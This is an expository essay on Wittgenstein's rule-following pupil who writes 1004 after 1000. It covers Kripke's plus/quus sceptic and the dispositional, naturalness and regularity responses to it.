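# Wittgenstein's pupil who writes 1004 after 1000

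## What does the pupil do after 1000, and why can his teacher not simply correct him?

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) describes a pupil whose teacher has trained him to write numbers in steps of two. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way. The thought experiment is about what it is to follow a rule. The book, published two years after Wittgenstein's death, consists of short numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an unnamed objector. The pupil appears in section 185, and philosophers call the remarks on rules around it the rule-following considerations.

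A rule in this sense is a standard that makes some steps correct and others incorrect, including steps that nobody has taken yet. Orders, formulas and signposts express rules. Using a word also involves following a rule, since someone who has learnt "red" or "plus" can use it correctly or incorrectly in cases that no teacher covered. This is why a story about elementary arithmetic came to matter for theories of meaning. The story bears on how anybody can know which rule another person is following, and on whether there is any fact about which rule it is. Even if nobody can know which rule a person is following, there may still be a fact about it.

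### The lesson up to 1000

The teaching starts before section 185. In sections 143 to 145 the teacher writes out rows of numerals and the pupil copies them, at first with the teacher guiding his hand. What follows depends on whether the pupil can then write 0 to 9 by himself, and Wittgenstein describes two ways he may fail. He may write the figures in random order, in which case communication stops. Or he may make a systematic mistake, such as copying every other number or turning 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. No sharp line separates the two kinds of mistake, though when the mistake is systematic a teacher is almost tempted to say that the boy has understood wrongly. The teacher may try to wean him from it, as from a bad habit, or accept his way of copying and present the usual way as a variant of it, but either attempt can fail.

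If all goes well, the teacher next shows the pupil how the figures 0 to 9 recur in the units and again in the tens, by underlining them and writing them beneath one another. At some point the pupil may continue the series on his own, with no model to copy. If he does not, further explanation will help only if he reacts to it in the right way. Wittgenstein says nobody can state how far the pupil must get before the teacher may say that he has mastered the system.

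A pupil who has a formula in mind can still apply it in more than one way, and what he does with it remains a criterion of whether he has understood. Wittgenstein makes this point in section 146 against the view that understanding is a state inside the pupil that produces the correct writing, however much of the series he has written. Nimrod Matan, in *Pedagogical influence in Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*, distinguishes two stages of such a lesson. At first the pupil repeats what the teacher has just done, so he need not understand anything and the teacher's example guarantees that the result is right, but when he reaches a new case he has nothing to repeat.

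By section 185 of *Philosophical Investigations*, the pupil has mastered the natural numbers, judged by the usual criteria. The teacher then teaches him to respond to orders of the form "+n" by writing 0, n, 2n, 3n and so on, so "+1" gives the natural numbers and "+2" the even ones. The teacher gives him exercises and tests on numbers up to 1000. The German word for these tests is *Stichproben*, spot checks, so the teacher need not have watched every step. Then the teacher asks him to continue "+2" beyond 1000.

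### Two rules that agree for 500 steps

Both what the teacher wants and what the pupil does have a simple formula. Let n be the number just written. The add-2 rule, which the teacher intends, gives as the next number

n + 2

and the pupil's rule gives

n + 2(1 + ⌊n/1000⌋)

where ⌊n/1000⌋ stands for the whole part of n/1000. Below 1000 the whole part is 0, so the second formula also comes to n + 2. From 1000 to 1999 the whole part is 1 and the formula adds 4; from 2000 to 2999 it adds 6. Starting from 0, the two series run like this:

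| Step | Number by the add-2 rule | Number by the pupil's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 250 | 500 | 500 |
| 500 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 501 | 1002 | 1004 |
| 502 | 1004 | 1008 |
| 503 | 1006 | 1012 |
| 751 | 1502 | 2006 |

A step accords with a rule when it is correct by that rule. The first 500 steps accord with both the add-2 rule and the pupil's rule, but at step 501, 1002 accords only with the add-2 rule and 1004 only with the pupil's. A teacher who had checked all of the first 500 steps would therefore have had no evidence in the written series for one rule over the other. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A longer test would have caught this pupil but missed one whose rule diverges later, because wherever the test stops, some rule adds 2 up to that number and something else beyond it.

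This arithmetic limits what the teacher can learn from the pupil's exercise book, but it leaves open whether something else about the pupil or the teacher settles which rule applies.

### What the teacher can say

The teacher tells the pupil to look at what he is doing, but the pupil does not understand. The teacher then says that he should have added two and points to how he began. The pupil answers that he thought this was how he had to do it. Pointing to the beginning cannot convince him that he has made a mistake, because his rule and the teacher's give the same numbers up to 1000. He sees the 500 steps that the teacher regards as adding 2 as examples of what he is still doing.

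In a variant, the pupil points to the series and says that he did go on in the same way. Whether two steps count as the same depends on the rule used to compare them, so the teacher cannot refute him by replying that the gap between the numbers has grown from 2 to 4. Similarly, a tax office that charges a higher rate above a certain income still applies the same schedule to everyone. Wittgenstein says in section 225 that the uses of "rule" and "same" are interwoven. In the next section he imagines someone who writes 1, 3, 5, 7 by working out 2x − 1 and wonders whether he is always doing the same thing or something different every time. An appeal to sameness thus presupposes the agreement about the rule that the teacher is trying to bring about.

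Repeating the old explanations would not help, since the pupil has taken in all of them. The teacher could give a new one and tell him to write 1002 after 1000. Nothing in the example prevents the pupil from obeying, and with enough drill he might learn to continue as the teacher intends, like the boy whose teacher weans him from a mistake in copying. But drill adds only finitely many examples, and the pupil still has to go on from them by himself.

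*Philosophical Investigations* suggests that the pupil "finds it natural" (*von Natur aus* in German) to understand the order "+2" as other people would understand the order to add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6 up to 3000. He has not made a slip, and he is not being obstinate. The longer order explains his understanding to other people, but he need not have it in mind or notice anything special about 1000. To him, "+2" calls for 1004 after 1000. Wittgenstein compares him to a person who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. If someone drew an arrow beside the hand to correct this person, he might read the arrow backwards too. Gestures and examples teach only a learner who already responds to them roughly as the teacher does.

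The teacher can still reply that 1002 is right because it accords with the order as he meant it, which is what the objector says in section 186. Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher, when he gave the order, also meant the pupil to write 1868 after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on for infinitely many such steps. The objector answers that the teacher meant the pupil to write the next number but one after every number he writes, and that all the particular steps follow from this. Wittgenstein replies that what follows from that sentence is just what is in question. The pupil can agree to every word of it and still write 1004. The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg points out in *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020) that "every number" might have meant every number up to 1000. Matan notices that "follow" has two senses here, since a person follows a rule and a step follows from it. The objector hopes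 that the logical relation between the rule and the step will guide the person following the rule.

In section 187, Wittgenstein still grants that the teacher knew 1002 should come after 1000, and that he may even say he meant it. This amounts to something like saying that if someone had asked the teacher at the time, he would have answered 1002. The mistake is to picture the act of meaning as the teacher's mind flying ahead and taking all the steps before the pupil reached them on paper.

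### The earlier version

Wittgenstein had already told the story with other numbers in the *Brown Book*, which he dictated in 1934–35. There the order is "Add 1", the numerals are groups of dashes, and the teacher's examples come from the range between 1 and 85. The pupil adds 2 after 100 and 3 after 300. Wittgenstein then compares the pupil's understanding of the order with the ordinary understanding of "Add 1 up to 100, then 2 up to 200, etc." This is a slip, since under that rule the pupil should add 3 from 200 onwards. The slip does not affect the argument, which does not depend on where the increment changes, and it does not appear in the version in *Philosophical Investigations*.

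More importantly, the *Brown Book* pupil gets some fifteen numbers right that no example covered, from 86 to 100, before he departs from what the teacher wants. A teacher who took success on new cases as proof of understanding would have concluded that he understood. The *Brown Book* also treats the teacher's claim that he would have given the right answer if asked as a hypothesis. Wittgenstein replies, "I dare say you would, but how can you be sure of it?" In section 187 he does not doubt the claim, because his objection there is about what it can explain.

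In both versions, Wittgenstein considers the idea that each step needs a new intuition, and says that "decision" would be more accurate. But he qualifies this. In section 186 he says only that it would "almost" be more correct to speak of a decision, and in the *Brown Book* he adds that this word is misleading too, since there may be no act of deciding, only an act of writing or speaking. His wording is therefore more guarded than readers sometimes assume when they take him to mean that the teacher is free to decide what comes after 1000.

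### Interpretations and customs

Each of the teacher's explanations put the rule another way, and none of them corrected the pupil. In section 198 Wittgenstein raises the general question of how a rule can show anyone what to do at a given point, when whatever he does will fit the rule on some interpretation. He answers that an interpretation "hangs in the air" along with the thing it interprets and cannot support it. The formula for the pupil's rule is a small example. Adding 6 from 2000 takes the pupil to 2996, where the words "6 up to 3000" do not make it entirely clear what he should do, since the next 6 would take him past 3000. Under the formula he writes 3002, but only if "whole part" is read in the usual way.

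Section 201 states the result as a paradox. A rule could not settle what anyone should do, because any action accords with it on some interpretation. The same action also conflicts with the rule on some other interpretation, so it would no longer make sense to speak of accord or conflict. Neither the teacher nor the pupil could then call 1004 right or wrong.

In the same section, Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. We reach it by giving one interpretation after another, as if each were satisfactory until we thought of the next. He takes this to show that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that we see this grasp, from case to case, in what people call following the rule and going against it. He proposes using the word "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. In this sense, "Write the next number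 but one" is an interpretation of "+2", while writing 1002 after 1000 is simply doing what the order says.

Training and custom take the place of interpretation. In section 198 Wittgenstein asks what a signpost has to do with a traveller's actions, and suggests that the traveller has learnt to react to it in a particular way. The objector protests that this explains only what caused people to go by signposts, not what going by one consists in. Wittgenstein replies that going by a signpost also requires a custom, a settled way in which people use signposts. Similarly, he says in section 190 that one criterion of how people mean a formula is the way they always use it and were taught to use it. In section 202 he adds that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it, so sincerity makes neither the pupil nor the teacher right.

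On Wittgenstein's account, justification has to stop somewhere. A teacher asked why he writes 1002 can cite the order, and then the explanation of the order, but he soon runs out of reasons. In section 217 Wittgenstein says that at this point he has reached bedrock and his spade is turned, and he is inclined to say "This is simply what I do." In section 219, just after the image of a rule as rails laid invisibly to infinity, he adds that he follows the rule blindly. "Blindly" describes how going on strikes the person who does it: he does not choose among possible continuations, because only one occurs to him. But the pupil could say the same of 1004, since he also runs out of reasons and goes on without choosing. If anything in these sections distinguishes him from his teacher, it is the custom of using such orders, and Wittgenstein leaves the reader to work out how much a custom can settle.

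Readers disagree about the example's purpose. Ginsborg counts Michael Dummett, Crispin Wright and Saul Kripke among those who read it as an attack on the ordinary idea that a rule requires some steps and excludes others. John McDowell and Barry Stroud read it as an attack only on a false philosophical picture of that idea.

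## How did Kripke turn the pupil into a problem about meaning?

In section 185 the pupil is the strange one, and the teacher takes for granted that he himself knows what he means by "+2". The American philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), put an ordinary competent adult in the pupil's place and asked what makes it true that she means addition by "+". He read Wittgenstein as answering that no fact makes it true.

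### 68 + 57

Suppose that a speaker has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone's sums have some upper limit, and Kripke chose a low one to keep the example simple. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects. He accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but he suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, which he calls quaddition, or quus for short. With ⊕ as its sign, the definition is

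x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both functions. Even 56 + 56, the largest she can have done, comes to 112 either way. But 68 ⊕ 57 is 5. The sceptic says that if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should answer 5.

Unlike the pupil, this speaker gives the answer that everyone expects, but the sceptic asks what entitles her to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 can be correct. It can be correct as the sum of the two numbers, and it can be correct as a use of the sign "+", given what she meant by it. The sceptic disputes only the second, so checking the calculation will not help her.

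Kripke could have made his argument with almost any word. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recalls his invented word "tabair", which applies to tables everywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, where it applies to chairs. Someone who has never been there has only used "table" in ways that also fit "tabair".

The sceptic asks about the past because he needs meaningful words to state his question, so he can't begin by denying that words mean anything now. But the kinds of facts that hold of the speaker today also held of her yesterday. So if no fact settles what she meant by "+" then, no fact settles what she means by it now.

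### Why the sceptic grants her every fact

So far this is only underdetermination, as with the pupil's exercise book. But Kripke's sceptic lets the speaker remember every sum she has done and every thought she has had, and gives her access to all the facts about her mind and behaviour. If she still finds no fact that settles that she meant addition, she cannot blame a poor memory or a lack of evidence, and the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. This is indeterminacy, a claim about what facts there are. Kripke says that even an omniscient being could not tell whether she meant plus or quus, and then explains that this being is "merely a dramatic device" for denying that there is any fact to know.

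Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, treats the talk of knowledge in Kripke's argument as dispensable. Ordinary scepticism says that our faculties are too weak to give us justified beliefs about some subject. Kripke's sceptic could not establish that, because he imagines a person with unlimited access to the facts. Alexander Miller (2024), in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, states the argument without mentioning knowledge. If the speaker means addition by "+", then some fact about her mental life, her dispositions or her social history constitutes her meaning it. No such fact does. Therefore she does not mean addition. Kripke supports the claim that no such fact exists by rejecting the candidates one by one, so the argument depends on his having considered every candidate and been right to reject each.

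Ginsborg dissents from this usual view and reads the speaker's lack of knowledge as an essential step in the argument. The speaker cannot justify her belief that 125 is the right way to go on from her earlier uses of "+", so she does not know it. Someone who does not know how to go on with a sign does not understand it, and so means nothing by it. According to Verheggen, Ginsborg traces this thought to Wittgenstein's own example, where a person who does not know to say 1002 after 1000 does not understand "+2".

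Ginsborg also asks why being unable to justify a belief, even with all those facts, should show that the belief is about nothing. Miller replies that the sceptic needs to assume this only for meaning, where it is hard to believe in truths that nobody could detect even in principle, just as it is hard to believe in a joke that nobody could ever find funny. Kripke's wording supports Miller, since he describes the challenge as "not really an epistemological one". On both readings, though, the sceptic ends up denying that the speaker means addition, rather than just denying that she can be sure of it.

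### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

Two older problems sound similar. David Hume, in the eighteenth century, asked what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that the future can resemble the past in more than one way, so even someone certain that nature is regular has to decide which regularity to expect. In *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, Hossein Khani adapts Goodman's example to the sceptic's purposes. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t has been green, so every one has also been grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but someone who expects emeralds to go on being grue will expect those first examined after t to be blue.

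Goodman assumes that "green" and "grue" have definite meanings. He asks about emeralds, and one dug up after t will turn out to be green or blue. Kripke's sceptic asks whether the speaker ever meant green, rather than grue, by "green". A new emerald cannot settle that, because if it is green and she calls it "green", the sceptic will say that she has misapplied the word, just as he says that she misapplied "+" when she answered 125.

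Kripke considered this "the most radical and original sceptical problem that philosophy has seen". *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* points out that he also compares it with problems in Hume, Goodman, W. V. Quine and perhaps George Berkeley. His claim of originality is reasonable when the problem is compared with those of Hume and Goodman, who do not deny that there are facts about what people mean. The claim is weaker in the case of Quine, who had already argued that no fact settles which of several translations of a foreign language is correct.

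### Two conditions on an answer

Kripke sets two conditions on any fact that is supposed to answer the sceptic. It must pick out addition over quaddition for every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody will ever add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls this the extensionality condition. The fact must also show why the speaker should say 125, which is the normativity condition. Predicting that she will say 125 is not enough, since people also make predictable mistakes. If nothing justifies her answer, she is taking what Kripke calls a leap in the dark.

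Philosophers disagree about how much the normativity condition demands. Boghossian takes it to express the familiar point that words have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and nothing else. Others think that meaning places speakers under obligations, or that what a speaker meant has to guide her when she answers. A fact that picked out addition as the standard for every case would largely meet the condition on Boghossian's reading, but might still fail to meet it on the stronger readings.

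### Rules, images and feelings

The speaker cannot answer the sceptic by citing her past sums, because they fit quaddition too. She may reply that she learnt "+" as a general procedure, not from a list of sums: to add x and y, count out x marbles, count out y marbles, push the two heaps together and count them all. This instruction, she may say, which she has remembered ever since, requires the answer 125.

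The sceptic now suggests that she may always have meant quount by "count". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone made the heap by joining two others and one of those held 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. All her past counting fits this meaning too. If she explains "count" by a further rule, he will reinterpret the words of that rule, much as the pupil could agree to "write the next number but one" and still write 1004. She can keep supplying rules for applying rules without end, or she can insist that one of them can be read only one way. But then she has to explain what is special about that rule, which is what the sceptic asked her in the first place.

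She might say that her words do not matter, because she had the thought of adding. The philosopher Colin McGinn complained that Kripke never showed how his argument extends to thoughts and concepts. Boghossian answers that the extension is straightforward. A thought, like a sentence, has conditions under which it is correct, and the sceptic can ask what makes hers a thought about addition. This assumes that some mental state or event carries the thought's content. Boghossian finds that assumption very plausible but admits that one could contest it.

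A mental image doesn't settle what the speaker means either. Suppose she pictures a green patch whenever she hears "green". The image helps only if she knows how to compare things with it, and she could use it as a sample of green or of grue. An image of two heaps of marbles pushed together shows one particular pair of numbers and doesn't determine what answer to give for 68 and 57.

Kripke also considers the suggestion that meaning addition is an experience with its own quality, which the speaker knows by introspection, as she knows that she has a headache. But even if she had a special feeling whenever she saw a plus sign, she could not work out from that feeling whether to answer 125 or 5. These candidates are easier to dismiss than dispositions, machines, simplicity and primitive states of meaning, where Kripke's rejection has met much more resistance.

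### The sceptical solution

If every candidate fails, it seems to follow that nobody ever means anything by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion insane and self-defeating, since the sentence stating it would then mean nothing either. One way to avoid it is to give a straight answer, which names a fact of the kind the sceptic says is missing. Kripke instead attributes to Wittgenstein a sceptical solution, modelled on Hume's treatment of causation. On this view, the sceptic is right that there is no such fact, but ordinary talk of meaning never needed one.

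Kripke now asks when people may say "Jones means addition by '+'", and what use it is to them, instead of asking what would have to be the case for it to be true. On his account, Smith may say it if Jones's answers agree often enough with those Smith is inclined to give, especially in simple cases. Jones may make mistakes, as long as he seems to be attempting the same procedure and does not give an answer as bizarre as 5 for 68 + 57.

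Kripke illustrates the usefulness of such talk with a customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer recites the numerals up to five and hands over an apple at each one. The transaction works because both of them are inclined to count in the same way. When people say that the grocer means five by "five", they mark him as someone they can deal with in this way. A person alone on an island since birth has nobody to agree or disagree with, so whatever seems right to him is right, and nobody can say that he was inclined to answer 125 but should have answered 5. Kripke takes this to be Wittgenstein's argument against the possibility of a private language.

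On this account, the people around the pupil may say that he has mastered "+2" while he writes the series up to 1000. Once he has written 1004, 1008, 1012 and stood by them, they may take this back, or say that he used to mean what they mean and has lapsed. Either way, they have stopped relying on him to continue as they do, but they have not discovered a fact about him that was hidden during the first 500 steps. If everyone else continued like the pupil, they would be equally entitled to say that the teacher had not understood the order.

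Kripke is not saying that 1002 is right because most people would write it. That would be a straight answer that relies on a fact about the community instead of a fact about the pupil, and Kripke says he is not offering necessary and sufficient conditions for following a rule.

### Does the solution undermine itself?

Boghossian doubts that the community is needed even for this. People may surely say that Jones means addition if he has given the sum in most cases so far, and this condition mentions only Jones. Smith's answers matter only while Smith is reliable. For example, a teacher who knew that he himself was drunk would not fault a pupil for answering differently. Kripke could hardly object that the word "sum" assumes meaning, because he also describes the practice in ordinary language.

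Boghossian's more serious charge is that nobody can coherently deny that there are facts about meaning. One way to deny them is to say that every statement of the form "this sentence means such and such" is false. But then no sentence means anything, and a sentence without a meaning cannot be false. Kripke avoids this problem by holding that such statements are not meant to state facts.

Boghossian argues that this position leads to a contradiction. Whether "snow is white" is true depends partly on what it means, so if there is no fact about what it means, there is no fact about whether it is true. The same goes for every other sentence. But anyone who says that some meaningful statements do not state facts must treat truth as a genuine property that those statements are not even candidates for. If calling a statement true were only a way of repeating it, every meaningful statement would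 be a candidate for truth. Whether something has a genuine property is a matter of fact, so Kripke's position requires facts about which sentences are true while also implying that there are none.

A related objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the sceptic's method to Kripke's solution. People can use the sentence "Jones means addition" correctly or incorrectly, whatever its purpose. If their rule is to say it of those who agree with them, the sceptic can ask what makes that their rule, rather than one that switches at some future date to those who disagree. Kripke foresaw this kind of complaint and replied that Wittgenstein has to describe the practice in our own language, and that this is no objection "unless he is to be prohibited from any use of language at all". This is a fair defence of describing the practice, but it does not answer Boghossian's charge, which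 concerns what Kripke denies.

George Wilson replies that Kripke's Wittgenstein never denied all facts about meaning. Wilson separates a basic conclusion, that there are no facts of the sort the sceptic asks for, from the radical conclusion that nobody means anything. The radical conclusion follows from the basic one only if we also assume what Wilson calls classical realism, the view that a word has a standard of correct use because a speaker or a community first singled out some property or function and then attached the word to it. On Wilson's reading, Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up classical realism, accepts the basic conclusion and rejects the radical one. It is then a fact that people mean things by their words, and Boghossian's charge does not apply.

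Wilson still has to explain what these facts are. He proposes that what people mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". Miller has objected that the same sceptical challenge defeats this proposal. The proposal also leaves unclear whether 1002 was already the right number when the teacher gave his order. Kripke himself writes that we need not suppose that any facts correspond to statements about what people mean, and most commentators read him literally. Boghossian's charge is therefore strong against the sceptical solution as they understand it. Wilson's version avoids the charge but depends on an account of meaning that he has only sketched.

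### How much of this is Wittgenstein?

Kripke presented "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke, as it presented a problem for him", and did not claim to be reporting Wittgenstein accurately. He thought Wittgenstein would probably have disapproved of many of his formulations, and he did not endorse the argument himself. Philosophers therefore often attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein", or "Kripkenstein".

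According to Verheggen, commentators almost unanimously rejected Kripke's interpretation, and few attribute the sceptical solution to Wittgenstein. Their main complaint is that Kripke builds on the paradox in section 201 but neglects the remark straight after it, where Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker found it incredible that Wittgenstein, who thought philosophical scepticism nonsensical, would have accepted a sceptic's premises. But many philosophers decided that the problem needed an answer, whoever had invented it, and looked for the fact that the sceptic says is missing.

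## What could make 1002 the right answer?

Wittgenstein grants in section 187 that the teacher would have said 1002 if someone had asked him during the lesson what comes after 1000. The pupil would have said 1004. Neither answer is in the exercise book, but each seems to reflect a fact about the person who would have given it. Philosophers call a standing tendency to respond in a certain way a disposition. Dispositions are the most widely discussed candidate for the fact that Kripke's sceptic says is missing.

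### What the teacher would have said

On the simplest dispositional theory, a speaker means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer questions of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum. The theory is reductive because it describes this disposition without mentioning meaning or understanding, and so explains meaning in terms of something more basic.

The theory gives a plausible account of the pupil. The teacher meant the add-2 rule, but the pupil understood the order as the pupil's rule, even during the first 500 steps. So 1002 is right by what the teacher meant, though 1004 is right by what the pupil understood.

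Kripke objects that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so large that a person would die before she had taken them in. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to be disposed to add. The same argument applies to the teacher, who could have meant a rule of adding 2 until the numerals are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, and adding 4 after that. Everything he would ever write or say fits this rule as well as it fits the add-2 rule, so his dispositions do not settle which he meant.

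People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that 28 is wrong by what Smith herself means by "+". But if her dispositions fix what she means, she means some other function and has calculated it correctly. A second pupil might understand "+2" as the teacher does but habitually make mistakes once the numbers reach four figures. If he writes the same numbers as the pupil in section 185, the simple theory gives no way to distinguish his mistake from the other pupil's misunderstanding.

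Finally, a disposition does not seem to meet Kripke's normativity condition, because it concerns what a speaker would say and not what she should say. In his words, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive."

### A machine that adds

Kripke rejects the reply that a person who means addition is like an adding machine, with all the answers fixed in advance. As Gandon (2019) explains in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, Kripke argues that the word "machine" is ambiguous, since it can refer to a program or to a physical object "made of metal and gears (or transistors and wires)". The sceptic can reinterpret a program's instructions as he reinterprets the teacher's order. A physical object can break down, and then what it does differs from what it should do.

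Suppose a mechanical counter goes up by 2 at each pull of a lever, but after 1000 it shows 1004. It may have a worn tooth on one of its wheels, or its maker may have built it to follow the pupil's rule. To tell whether it has malfunctioned, we have to know what the maker intended it to do, and that is the kind of fact the sceptic doubts.

Kripke based this argument on sections 193 to 195 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein asks whether we forget that the parts of a machine can bend, break off or melt. Gandon agrees that Wittgenstein contrasts an ideal machine with a real one, but doubts that he was thinking of computer programs. Wittgenstein's examples are mechanisms such as a crank and slider, and he had trained as an engineer. In kinematics, the study of how machine parts move one another, engineers assume that every part is perfectly rigid, so the drawing of a machine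 seems to contain all its future movements. A teacher who thinks that his order already contains 1002 is treating a person's future steps the same way.

### From a fragile glass to a clearheaded speaker

In 1984 Simon Blackburn answered the objection that our dispositions are finite. He pointed out that a glass is fragile, and that there are infinitely many places, times and blows at which it could show this. It would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. If a glass can have a disposition that covers infinitely many cases, perhaps a person can too. The right answer for enormous numbers would be the one she would reach by repeating, often enough, the procedures she is disposed to use.

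The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, so Blackburn cannot assume that a person uses the procedure for addition and not one for quaddition. It also reports Boghossian's 2015 reply that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine a person adding numbers too large for any human to take in, we have to give her something like a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not show that she actually has the ability to become world champion.

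Boghossian's reply still applies to the "+2" series, even though the series might seem to suit Blackburn better than sums do. Most steps change only the last digit or two, so the writer need not take in the whole numeral, but only someone with endless time and paper would go on repeating that small step forever.

Jared Warren (2018), in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster*, which appeared in print in 2020, starts from mistakes instead, because he thinks that the problem of finite dispositions depends on them. On his account, a speaker means addition if she has a stable disposition to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her thinking: she is not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover, and there are no mind-bending chemicals in the air. Let s(n) be the number of sums among her first n answers, and e(n) the number of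 other answers. Her disposition is stable if

e(n)/s(n) → 0 as n grows

so occasional slips do not matter. If we extend this test to the pupil and count his steps against the add-2 rule, the ratio is zero for 500 steps and then increases without limit. Counted against his own rule, it stays at zero. He therefore follows the pupil's rule on this account, assuming that he is clearheaded, as Wittgenstein's description suggests.

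Alexander Miller objects to this account in his book *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning* (2024) and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he wrote with Olivia Sultanescu. A speaker could have the disposition Warren describes because she means addition and answers correctly, or because she means some function like quaddition and keeps answering incorrectly. "Normal" conditions would have to rule out every such alternative function, and there are infinitely many. Miller does not see how they could do this without requiring that she mean addition, which would make the account circular.

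A defender of Warren can answer that this takes too much for granted. If meaning addition simply is having the disposition, a speaker who has it cannot mean anything else. The account's plausibility then depends on its results in particular cases, and Smith's is a difficult one. If she forgets to carry when she is sober and well rested, she does not mean addition on this account, even if she would readily admit her mistake after counting out two heaps of 19 apples.

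Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie the meaning of each word to a disposition to use that word. If all of a speaker's dispositions together fix what she means by all her words, Smith's readiness to accept 38 as the right answer can count too. This would also help distinguish the two pupils who write 1004, since the one who has merely slipped would presumably accept correction, whereas the pupil in section 185 does not understand what the teacher is objecting to. Dispositions can therefore explain a good deal about why 1004 is a misunderstanding, but they do not exclude the long-numeral rule. It is also unclear how they could make 1002 the number that anyone should write.

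### Is the add-2 rule simpler?

A teacher who had only the exercise book to go by would have good reason to expect 1002, because adding 2 is the simplest rule that fits the first 500 steps. He would be wrong about this pupil. A rule's simplicity is useful evidence that someone is following it, but that does not mean its simplicity makes it the rule he is following.

Kripke suggests that someone "under the influence of too much philosophy of science" might appeal to simplicity. He replies, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Wittgenstein on Rules* (2023) recounts, that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if we understand what each states. The sceptic claims that there is no fact for "she meant plus" or "she meant quus" to state, and calling one simpler does not supply such a fact. Kripke adds that a speaker knows without inference that 125 fits what she meant, and does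 not work out her meaning by looking for the best explanation of her past sums.

David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), gave simplicity a different role. He thought some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things which share them really are alike. Having unit charge is perfectly natural, and being green is more natural than being grue. Neither adding nor quadding is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because it is defined as giving either the sum or 5, depending on the case. Lewis concluded that quadding is to that extent a less eligible thing to intend. On this view naturalness helps determine meaning and is not just evidence for it. If two interpretations fit a speaker's use of a word equally well, the more natural one is correct.

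If use includes dispositions, Lewis need not say that the pupil meant the add-2 rule, since that rule does not fit the pupil's readiness to write 1004. Naturalness matters when a person's dispositions fit more than one rule. The teacher's dispositions fit both the add-2 rule and the long-numeral rule, and Lewis can say that the teacher meant the add-2 rule because it is more natural.

Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both the properties that make things alike and mathematical functions. The pupil's rule illustrates the difficulty. Its formula, n + 2(1 + ⌊n/1000⌋), is longer than n + 2 but contains no "or". The sign for "whole part" may hide one, depending on which mathematical signs we treat as basic. Lewis measured naturalness by the length of a definition in terms of the fundamental properties of physics, and it is not obvious that physics determines which mathematical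 signs are basic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people normally have authority over what they mean. We accept the teacher's word that he meant the add-2 rule unless we have a special reason to doubt it. If what he meant depends on how natural a function is, it is hard to see why he should have this authority, since he has no special knowledge of that.

### Ordinary regularity

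James Shaw tried to keep Lewis's idea without his theory of properties. In *Wittgenstein on Rules* (2023), he proposes that a speaker means addition because it is "the most regular and uniform continuation" of the clearly good answers she has already given. On this view, 1002 is the right answer after 1000 because it continues the series most regularly. Shaw means "regular" in the everyday sense that a schoolchild understands. He argues that appealing to regularity does not assume any facts about meaning, because the tides would be more or less regular even if nobody had ever existed to describe them.

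In her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sultanescu objects that Shaw assumes what he needs to show. Addition may be the most regular way to extend part of a function, but the sceptic asks how a speaker's use of "+" came to pick out any function, or even part of one.

In *Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (2025), by Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, Oskari Kuusela objects that what counts as the same depends on the rule, as Wittgenstein said, so sameness cannot justify one way of following a rule over another. Another contributor imagines a sceptic who suggests that the speaker always meant to go on in the "quame" way, which means going on in the same way for numbers below 57 and answering 5 otherwise.

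Shaw replies that he is saying what meaning consists in, not offering the speaker a reason that would satisfy every doubter. He reads Wittgenstein as concluding that the teacher has no such reason, since nothing the teacher could give the pupil would be sure to make him write 1002. As for regularity, the sceptic lets the speaker use her present language, and Shaw thinks that in this language, asking why addition continues her answers most regularly is about as strange as asking why 2 + 2 is 4.

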